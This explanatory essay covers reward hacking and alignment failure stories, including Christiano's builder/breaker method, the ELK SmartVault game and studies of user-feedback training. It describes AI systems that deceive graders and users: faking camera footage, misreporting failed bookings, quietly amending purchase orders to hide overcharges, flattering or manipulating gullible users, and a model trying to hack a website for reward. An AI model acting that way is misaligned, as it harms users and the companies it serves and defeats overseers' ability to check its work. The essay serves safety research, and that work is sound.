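# How an AI assistant could do harm while still being rewarded, and how to design against it

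## How can harmful behaviour earn a reward?

An AI assistant is a language model trained to carry out people's requests, from answering a question to working for hours with a browser and a code editor. In part of this training, the assistant attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a model that imitates people's ratings, another AI or an automatic test. The stretch of behaviour that the grader scores as one unit is called an episode.

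This procedure does not guarantee that high scores go to good work. A grader sees only part of what the assistant did and can misjudge that part. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore write failure stories early enough to change the training method. These are concrete accounts of how a given method could produce a harmful assistant. Each story has to explain how harmful behaviour could score well, or at least avoid a low score.

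### How companies train an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not yet respond to a user. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

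Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it to imitate good replies to example requests. It learns the form of an answer at this stage, which doesn't yet involve a reward.

Writing good replies by hand is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, so developers collect comparisons. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes how people compare replies and pick the more helpful or accurate one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict what people will prefer. Anthropic engages crowd workers to make these choices, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model.

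The classic reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each reply a single score, *r*. It predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of 88%. Because the scores predict which reply a rater would pick, an accurate reward model will give a high score to a certain kind of error if raters are reliably fooled by it.

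The reward model scores answers in place of the human raters for the rest of training, because people could not read every answer the assistant produces. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a reward model to judge open-ended quality, which no program can check. The recipe also lowers the scores of over-long answers, a small manual correction to the grader.

For some tasks, a program can check the result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from training runs on one or a few processors, lists the typical checks: a unit test (a short program that runs the code and inspects its output), an exact match with a known answer, or a measure of overlap with one. Flattery has no effect on a unit test, but the test covers only what its author thought to include.

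Reinforcement learning uses scores in much the same way whichever grader supplies them. The model makes several attempts, and the grader scores them. The algorithm then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, so over many rounds the model drifts towards whatever scores well.

### Reward and value

The reward a behaviour earns can differ from its value, which is how good or bad it was for the user, the developer and everyone else it affected. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, it can earn the reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

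Researchers call the number used in training the proxy reward, and the value it stands in for the true reward. The true reward is an idealisation that nobody has in a form a computer can read, so developers train on the proxy instead.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the danger. Their definition concerns policies. A policy, written π, is a complete way of behaving: it fixes the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy earns on average, and J₂(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

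J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if changing from some behaviour π in the set to another, π′, raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

A robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows how easily a reasonable proxy reward can fail. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy score while lowering the true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although those two rooms are worth twice as much. A proxy can also fail by ignoring small differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving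 1 for every room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that when the set includes every policy, including random mixtures, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such functions slope in different directions, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

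By this standard practically every grader in use is hackable, so the definition doesn't help much in identifying the dangerous ones. It establishes only that some change in behaviour would raise the grade while doing harm, not that training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and proposes another, which Liu, Sun and Zheng state compactly in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Their version starts from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over that policy's behaviour to count as a proxy at all. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with *less* true reward than the reference policy had. This definition tests whether training made things worse, which is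 closer to what a developer wants to know.

Experiments have found reward hacking, though not in every case. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and others built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Verma reports a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has to report on a company's accounts, but some of the figures are missing. It can write an honest report that admits the gap, which has a value of 6 and earns a reward of 6 from the grader. It can also invent the figures and write a polished false report. The grader can't tell that the figures are invented and gives this report a reward of 8, but the user acts on it and loses money, so its value is −4.

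At the start the assistant writes the false report 1% of the time. A simple learning rule called *exponential weights* multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(learning rate × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of the false report against the honest one therefore grow, at every step, by the factor

exp(learning rate × reward difference) = exp(0.5 × (8 − 6)) = e ≈ 2.72.

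The odds of the false report start at 1 to 99. After *t* steps they are eᵗ/99, which passes even odds when *t* exceeds ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so the false report becomes more likely than not at the fifth step.

| Step | Probability of the false report | Average reward | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
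| 5 | 60.0% | 7.2 | 0.0 |

A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. The update does not use the figure of −4, so making the false report ten times as harmful would not slow its spread.

Making the behaviour rarer at the outset helps less than one might expect. Under this rule, a behaviour that starts with a probability of one in a million still passes 50% at step 14. Only a starting probability of exactly zero is safe, because training never reinforces behaviour that the model never tries. Verma makes much the same point in a chapter title, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

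Exponential weights overstate how quickly a rare behaviour grows, however, because practical algorithms learn from attempts that the model makes. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the alignment research group Geodesic, works through a standard rule of this kind, in which the push a behaviour receives is proportional to both its advantage over the average reward and its current probability. With the numbers above and the same learning rate, the false report would need more than fifty steps to reach 50%, instead of five. A one-in-a-million behaviour might never be reinforced, since it has only about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in 64,000 attempts.

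Geodesic applied the rule to a model that could solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and could cheat successfully on all of them. When both strategies started out equally likely, the model learned to cheat. When cheating started out rare, the model learned the faithful solution first, then switched to cheating if training continued long enough. In some simulated runs, a chance early success at cheating led the model to cheat even from a starting point that looked safe on average. These are toy models, and Geodesic does not offer them as proof about large language models. They do suggest that a low starting probability of cheating delays it but does not prevent it if training runs long enough.

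Even a grader that looks excellent in a spot check can prefer the false report. Suppose the assistant in the example also writes careless reports, with value 0 and reward 1, and starts with 69% honest, 30% careless and 1% false reports. Over this mixture, reward and value have a correlation of about 0.9, so the grader would pass a spot check easily. Under exponential weights, the average value rises from 4.1 to 5.4 as the careless reports disappear, then falls to 5.0, 3.7, 1.6 and −0.8 by the fifth step, while the reward climbs throughout. By the third step the assistant is worse than when it started, which is reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in published experiments, where the true reward grew with the proxy for a time and then collapsed.

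### Hacking, tampering and seeking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as in the false report. Reward tampering is a special case in which the system corrupts the process that produces the reward. An assistant would be tampering if it opened the file where the grader stores its scores and typed in a 10. Some researchers distinguish tampering from merely gaming a reward, but Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.

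Reward-seeking concerns why a model acts as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A system can hack a reward without representing a grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learning program with no notion of a grader circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The forum post *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case in which a model has memorised a table of good actions for every training task, so it earns full reward without ever representing reward.

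Conversely, a reward-seeking assistant that believes its grader rewards honesty will write an honest report, and will look exactly like an assistant that cares about the user. The two behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues add that the boundary is blurred, since models can be aware of their situation to different degrees.

### Six ways in which reward and value come apart

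The code example in the table comes from Højmark and colleagues, and the sensor example comes from Skalse and colleagues. The other examples come from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The trading case is hypothetical.

| How reward and value come apart | Example |
|---|---|
| The user likes what harms them | An assistant matches its answers to the user's stated views, whether or not they are true |
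| The grader cannot judge the work | A robot claw moves between the camera and a ball, and human raters think it has grasped the ball |
| The assistant can pass a test without doing the task | A model adds an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading script looks for it |
| The harm falls on others or comes later | A trading system makes its profit through illegal manipulation and destabilises the market |
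| The assistant alters the grader's information | A system interferes with the sensor or the memory register that supplies the reward |
| The behaviour is good in training but the aim behind it is wrong | An agent that should open boxes learns to collect keys |

In the last row, the grader makes no mistake. Each box took one key, and in training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was both rewarded and the right thing to do. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently kept collecting keys it could no longer use. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A better grader would not have caught it in training, because the agent's behaviour there was correct.

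The six can overlap. An assistant that deletes a failing test passes without doing the task and also alters the grader's information. If the developer makes the test files read-only, the assistant can no longer delete the test, but it can still write code that returns the expected answers only for the test's inputs.

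## How is a failure story built and tested?

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, explained how he builds and uses failure stories. He thinks of a training method that might produce a safe AI, then looks for a plausible story in which the same method produces a dangerous one. If he finds one, he changes the method and starts again.

He defines a dangerous AI as one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, which he calls egregious misalignment. He also rejects any method that is uncompetitive, meaning it costs far more than ordinary training or produces a much weaker AI, because somebody would probably use the cheaper, more dangerous method instead. One plausible failure story is enough to rule out a method, even if the story is unlikely.

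In logical terms, he is looking for a method M such that

for every plausible world W, M is safe in W.

Nobody can check every world, but it is often easy to find one in which M fails. Computer scientists use a similar approach to write programs that must work on every input. They keep a short list of inputs on which earlier attempts failed, write a program that handles the whole list, search for a new input on which it fails, and add that input to the list. Failure stories correspond to these inputs. Failing to find a new story doesn't prove the method safe, and Christiano does not expect a proof. He hopes for good arguments, backed by some years in which people try to find a failure story and can't.

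### Christiano's three rounds

Christiano begins with training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One part of it learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a reward model learns from their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose video should get the best rating.

If the predictor comes to understand the world better than the raters do, it can foresee that some plans would gain influence over people and machines in ways the raters can't see. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show false footage. That footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search picks the plan that produces it. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone, because it ranks plans by their predicted rating.

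Christiano adds detail to test whether the story is consistent. The AI might be designing a computing cluster. It might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, who might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. He can also make the training more specific, for example by supposing that developers spend 10% of their budget on human ratings of the AI's current plans. Each added detail could reveal a contradiction within the story or with what people know about the world. He found no contradiction in this one. Christiano thought such an outcome was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and the possibility was enough for him to look for another method.

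An obvious fix is to give the raters AI helpers that point out consequences they have missed. Several proposals do this, including debate, in which AIs argue over an answer in front of a human judge. These proposals break a judgement that is too hard for a person into pieces a helper can handle.

Christiano's failure story for this whole family of methods involves knowledge that can't be broken into pieces. An AI learns a model of the physical world from a great deal of video. The model predicts what the cameras will show and what will happen off screen, such as what code a computer is running. Training found the model through a search far more complex than any calculation the AI can do while it is running, with too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise, so no helper can retrace the search. Competitors who use the model will outdo developers who refuse to rely on it. But if developers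 do rely on it, the AI may again find a plan in which off-screen computers take over the cameras, and the raters can't access the off-screen predictions that would reveal the plan.

In his next proposal, *imitative generalisation*, training searches instead for a model of the world that people can understand, with AI help if necessary, and use to predict the same videos themselves. They could then use the model to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

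The story he told against this proposal is, by his own account, exotic. The best predictive model simulates atoms. It reads the recorded video directly off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it, so it predicts the video without any account of what a camera or a person is. Training scores each candidate model by, roughly,

log P(model) + log P(videos | model).

Simpler models have a higher P(model), and more accurate ones have a higher P(videos | model). Adding an account of how atoms make up people lowers P(model) without improving the predictions, which were already right. Training therefore drops that account, even though it is the part of the model that people need.

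This story contradicts itself, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate itself in full detail. Christiano removed the atom-level simulation and examined the rest of the story. Any AI has to reason about some of the world in rough, high-level terms, but those terms could still be finer than the ones people use, or alien to them. An account that translated them into human terms would again add complexity without improving the predictions. He judged that the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving the method.

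If a story depends on an odd feature of the world, Christiano may openly assume that the world lacks this feature and discard every story that needs it. If all his methods fail and he has no new ideas, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general argument that the problem has no solution, which he would also count as a success. If a precise method survives every attack, the next step is to build it and test it in practice.

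### The SmartVault game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this procedure into a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. The paper's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond. Like the AI in the camera story, the AI that runs the SmartVault predicts what the video will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose video people will like. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

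If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will show a false picture, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The builder therefore adds a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to tell people what the predictor has worked out. One round of the game goes like this:

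1. The builder proposes a method: train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to judge with confidence, and hope that it stays honest about harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor and the people each reason with a network of facts linked by probabilities, known as a Bayes net, but their networks contain different facts.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce. This *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's network and puts them into human terms. If the network records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault.
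4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, and can demand more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new method.

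People judge the training scenes correctly, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same score. If people make even a few mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it copies those mistakes. But when the SmartVault faces a theft that no person could detect on video, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone is not enough, since the model may be ignorant. The model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer many different hypothetical questions about diamonds and rooms. A wrong answer is plainly wrong if it concerns a concrete fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, rather than a borderline case. The best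 evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft while denying that a theft took place.

Christiano and colleagues played several more rounds, and the breaker had a reply to every proposal.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and supplies the true answers | The reporter imitates a perfectly thorough watcher, who catches every trick a person could invent but misses one that uses physics nobody knows |
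| AI helpers first teach people more about the world | Training a predictor may be a cheaper way to gain knowledge than explaining things to people, so on any reasonable budget the predictor stays ahead |
| Training penalises complicated reporters, since simulating a person's whole way of thinking seems harder than looking up a fact | The simulator stays the same size however large the predictor grows, while the translator may become more and more complicated |
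| Training penalises reporters that wait for the predicted video before they answer | A reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it is clear that people will believe so, and if the thief rigs the camera first, that moment comes before the theft |
| Training penalises answers that do not fit together across many scenes | The reporter learns to keep its false answers consistent, as far as people can check |

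Some of these replies are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues thought their case against consistency checks was far from conclusive, and they left open whether a clever choice of training scenes could make answering honestly require less computation than the alternative.

ARC then opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that handled every known counterexample, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The contest produced new strategies for the builder but did not solve the problem. In 2026 Anthropic still listed ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

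### An assistant that pays invoices

The same game can be played with an ordinary office assistant. Suppose a company receives 200 supplier invoices a week. The assistant compares each one with its purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price, and either pays the invoice or holds it for a query. On Friday it writes a one-page summary, which the manager rates from 1 to 10. The builder uses this rating as the reward and treats each week as one episode.

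Every week, five invoices charge more than the order allows. If the assistant holds them, the summary lists five open problems and the manager gives the assistant a 7. Each problem that disappears from the list adds 0.4 to the rating, so an assistant that pays all five gets a 9. The company loses money, but the reward stays high because the summary doesn't show the price on each order. The assistant needs no special ability to learn this behaviour, because training can find it by accident. In some weeks the assistant overlooks an overcharge, the summary looks cleaner and the rating goes up, so training reinforces the carelessness.

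The smallest fix is a spot check. Each Friday a clerk draws 20 of the 200 invoices at random and compares them with their orders. If the clerk finds that the assistant paid an overcharge, the rating drops by 6 points.

| Overcharges paid | Rating gained | Chance that the clerk finds one | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 27% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 41% | 2.5 |

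The average deduction is larger than the gain in every row, and the same is true for two or four overcharges. Training now favours holding the invoices, so the failure story no longer works.

In the next round, the breaker suggests that the assistant could pay only the overcharges that the clerk won't check. The builder asks how it would know which those are, since the clerk draws the sample after the payments go out. The breaker has no answer, so this version fails. But the assistant doesn't need to know if every invoice matches its purchase order. It has permission to amend purchase orders, because buyers and suppliers often agree on changes, so it can raise the price on the order to match the invoice and then pay. The summary lists no problems, the clerk finds nothing, and the rating is 9. The company loses the money as before, and it also loses the record it would need to claim the money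 back.

Training could produce this behaviour because the assistant already makes many legitimate amendments. Occasionally it makes one that nobody agreed to, which removes a problem from the summary and raises the reward. The assistant has to learn that an amendment can remove a mismatch, but it doesn't need to know that the clerk exists. The story ends when the builder withdraws the assistant's permission to amend orders and gives the job to the purchasing department.

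However, some frauds leave every record in order. For example, two suppliers that appear to compete for the company's business secretly have the same owner. One always bids high, so the other can charge 15% too much and still win. The builder tries to catch such cases by making the assistant answer "Do any of our competing suppliers have the same owner?" at the end of each summary. During training, clerks investigate and mark the answer right or wrong, and the mark counts towards the reward.

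The breaker describes an assistant that works out what the clerks will conclude and gives that as its answer. The owner has registered one of the firms in a cousin's name, so the clerks find nothing. A truthful "yes" would be marked down as a false alarm, so the assistant falsely answers "no" and earns full marks, and the company goes on overpaying. Training would produce this behaviour because the clerks sometimes make mistakes, and an assistant that predicts their conclusions scores better than one that reports the facts. The assistant needs much more ability than in the earlier rounds, since it has to uncover the hidden owner and predict what the clerks will miss.

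The breaker can meet all the conditions of the SmartVault game. The assistant understands the question, because it answers correctly when the ownership is public. Its answer in this case is plainly wrong, because one person owns both firms. The assistant also knows that they share an owner. It forecasts supplier prices for the company's budget, and its forecasts for these two firms are accurate only because it treats their bids as one person's decision.

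The smallest change that rules out this failure is to plant cases in which the company already knows the truth. An auditor sets up pairs of sham suppliers, hides the connection between them as well as possible, and marks the assistant's answers. An assistant that predicts the clerks' answers now loses marks. The SmartVault table already contains the next failure story, in which the assistant could learn to report every scheme an auditor could invent and deny the rest. The change still helps, because a careless assistant could do the damage before, but now only one that can outthink a professional auditor could.

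### Counterexamples and scenarios

Many stories about dangerous AI have a different purpose. In one, written at the eighth AI Safety Camp, a company called MegaAI trains an assistant named Friendlyface. Three AI judges score its decisions, one for legality, one for the user's health and one for whether the user will be glad of the decision in hindsight. Friendlyface passes every test. The safety team asks for more time, gets four weeks and can't prove that anything is wrong, so MegaAI releases Friendlyface. Users love it, but it gradually takes control of the company and then of almost everything else, and nobody learns its real goal.

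A builder could do little with this scenario because it doesn't explain what Friendlyface was after, why training with those three judges produced that aim, or how Friendlyface still earned high scores. A breaker would have to add those explanations to turn the scenario into a counterexample. The builder could then change a judge or the training data and see whether the disaster still followed. The scenario's detail is about other things, such as board meetings, lawsuits and a rival's botched launch. These make it vivid and show how commercial pressure could override a safety team, a danger the SmartVault game leaves out. Its writers wanted to raise awareness and said they were not predicting events.

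Every event added to a forecast makes the whole forecast less probable, but a counterexample only has to be possible. The breaker therefore adds detail to check that the story can be completed without a contradiction.

### Why plan for unlikely cases?

A common objection is that researchers who work this way spend their effort on cases that will probably never arise. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They also expect the worst case to be easier to study in one respect, because researchers can try many methods on simple examples without waiting for experiments.

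Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. The assumption is usually false, but a system that is secure under it is also secure when nobody is listening. Unlikely dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels training data, but guesses that there are 100 dangers about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

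Shlegeris also gives a reason to be careful with counterexamples. A misaligned AI that is already running will look for any gap in the defences, so closing half of them achieves little. Training isn't a search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half of those models were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The human simulator shows that good scores don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest one.

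Readers can easily mistake the breaker's cases for predictions, as Abram Demski points out in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Researchers who warn that an AI might seize control of its own reward mean that reward alone can't rule this out. They need not believe that AIs trained by reward will generally do it.

Demski also adapts the game to probabilities. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one coin lands heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins the builder can ignore that risk. The clerk's spot check relies on similar reasoning. It misses most overcharges but catches enough to make paying them a losing strategy.

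### Who decides what is plausible?

Real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets or simulate atoms, so a method might fail in these imaginary cases and still work in practice. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do some reasoning of this kind, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. A larger and messier network is more likely to have some part with a given good property, but less likely to have that property in every part. This argument supports starting with simple cases, but it isn't evidence that success there will carry over. Christiano accepts that a method could pass the simple cases and fail the complex ones, and he would turn to the complex cases next.

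The word "plausible" is also vague. One critic pointed out that the same general worry seems to count against every method, because nobody can fully control what patterns of thought training produces. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that he keeps asking what the model learned, why that did well in training, and why it later does harm. He can't specify a billion parameters, so after a limited number of questions he decides whether the story still seems possible. He admitted that this takes judgement, and the critic still did not feel able to apply his method.

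Christiano again cites cryptography as a precedent, saying that researchers in its early days told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. The conditions that a breaker must meet in the SmartVault game are a step toward exact definitions, but they cover only false answers to straightforward questions.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a different problem in a discussion with Demski. A builder who keeps retreating from speculative dangers may end up with strange, complicated methods and abandon simple ones that would have worked. In Turner's example, a model rewarded for approaching a diamond might come to value either diamonds or whatever produces the reward. Turner thinks this depends on which concepts the model already has and which of them early training strengthens, and that people could find out by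 experiment. A breaker's objection can lead people to give up on ordinary reinforcement learning before anyone has run those experiments.

Demski replied that the builder can answer an objection by testing the assumption behind it, and should return to discarded ideas when work on the alternatives stalls. Turner agreed that a game played this way could be productive, and said the complaint was about how people had usually played it. They still disagreed about how much experiments can settle, because Demski doubts that observations of today's systems will hold for much more capable ones. Turner's complaint is a good reason to record an objection as an open question until someone tests it, though it does not refute any particular counterexample.

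### Theory, experiment and the odds

Christiano never claimed that failure stories on paper could replace experiments, and he expected the practical work to take far more effort than the theory even if a method succeeded on paper. In 2021 he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no known plausible failure story. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter. In the SmartVault report he put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He acknowledged that his optimism rested largely on intuition.

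ARC has since moved from stories towards mathematics. It wants to predict a network's behaviour by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it many times and counting the results. Such a prediction could reveal a rare catastrophic behaviour that never appeared in a test. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this.

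David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that the plan could work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that any explanation of a language model has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the explanation may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, a deceptive model could pass.

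Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's aim had become clearer. ARC now tries to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from the outside world, preferably simple ones. The good behaviour of a whole model is much too complicated to count as a simple fact. He thinks the new plan is bolder and easier to prove wrong, so ARC should succeed or fail sooner.

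ARC has made little progress on one part of the original problem, which is detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as the SmartVault does when it fakes the video. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet expressed this goal as a mathematically precise conjecture, and the work has mostly been set aside for now.

Christiano's forecasts have changed too. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks recent evidence makes it look more likely that training against bad behaviour will produce models that still seek reward and only try harder to avoid a penalty. He mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website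 that hosts AI models, to get a reward, and sees no conceptual gap between that and an attempt to take over a government. He also concedes part of the case for experiment, writing that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work.

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) criticises what researchers did with the theory. Christiano and others had proposed ways to help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Ngo argues that in practice they trained language models with human feedback, and that someone interested only in more capable AI would have done most of the same work. That work led to products such as ChatGPT. Christiano defends it by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this unconvincing, because OpenAI's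 own comparison found that people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained on examples alone. Ngo's criticism does not affect the logic of the camera story, which warns about training with human feedback, the method that became standard.

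## What if users reward an assistant for something that harms them?

The manager in the invoice example rated a summary that left out the prices. A user rating a conversation can read the whole reply, but usually has to rate it before seeing its effects.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job and open a café with her savings, but by her own figures she couldn't cover the rent. The assistant could work through the figures and advise her to wait, or it could praise her courage and tell her the plan looks solid. Her only feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, given as soon as she has read the reply. If users like her approve of the candid reply 60% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time, training makes flattery more common. The café closes eight months later, but nothing connects her loss to the assistant's encouragement.

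Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. As with the overlooked overcharges in the invoice example, the assistant doesn't have to intend harm. Even occasional flattery is enough for training to reinforce the habit.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat an immediate rating as a forecast. The user judges the reply by how well she expects things to turn out, so that, roughly,

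rating = expected outcome, given what the user believes after reading the reply

value = expected outcome, given how things really are.

A reply can therefore get a higher rating either by improving the user's prospects or by only making her think they are better, and the second is often easier.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training relies on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users in four settings.

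| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking a drug | Encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking help | No mention of an error in the booking tool, which the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | Advice that leads an undecided user to try something harmful and enjoy it at first | Leave out the risks |
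| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, who scored them. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring ones thumbs-down, then used an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to update the model from these labels. The next round started with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one several times larger.

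In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful reply, which is hard to believe of people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rated replies sensibly. The model learned to encourage those 2% and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could tell which users could be gamed because each conversation opened with some background on the user. For the users who could be gamed, the background hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. For the rest, it suggested that they made their own decisions. After training, the model gave opposite advice to two users whose messages were almost identical apart from these traits. Differences in background other than gullibility worked too.

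Even if only 2% of users can be gamed, training can reward an assistant for encouraging them. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a user who can be gamed and loses one point with anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but no other user's rating offsets it.

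Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language gave little warning. Scores often did not change even when every simulated user could be gamed. When 2% of therapy users could be gamed, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

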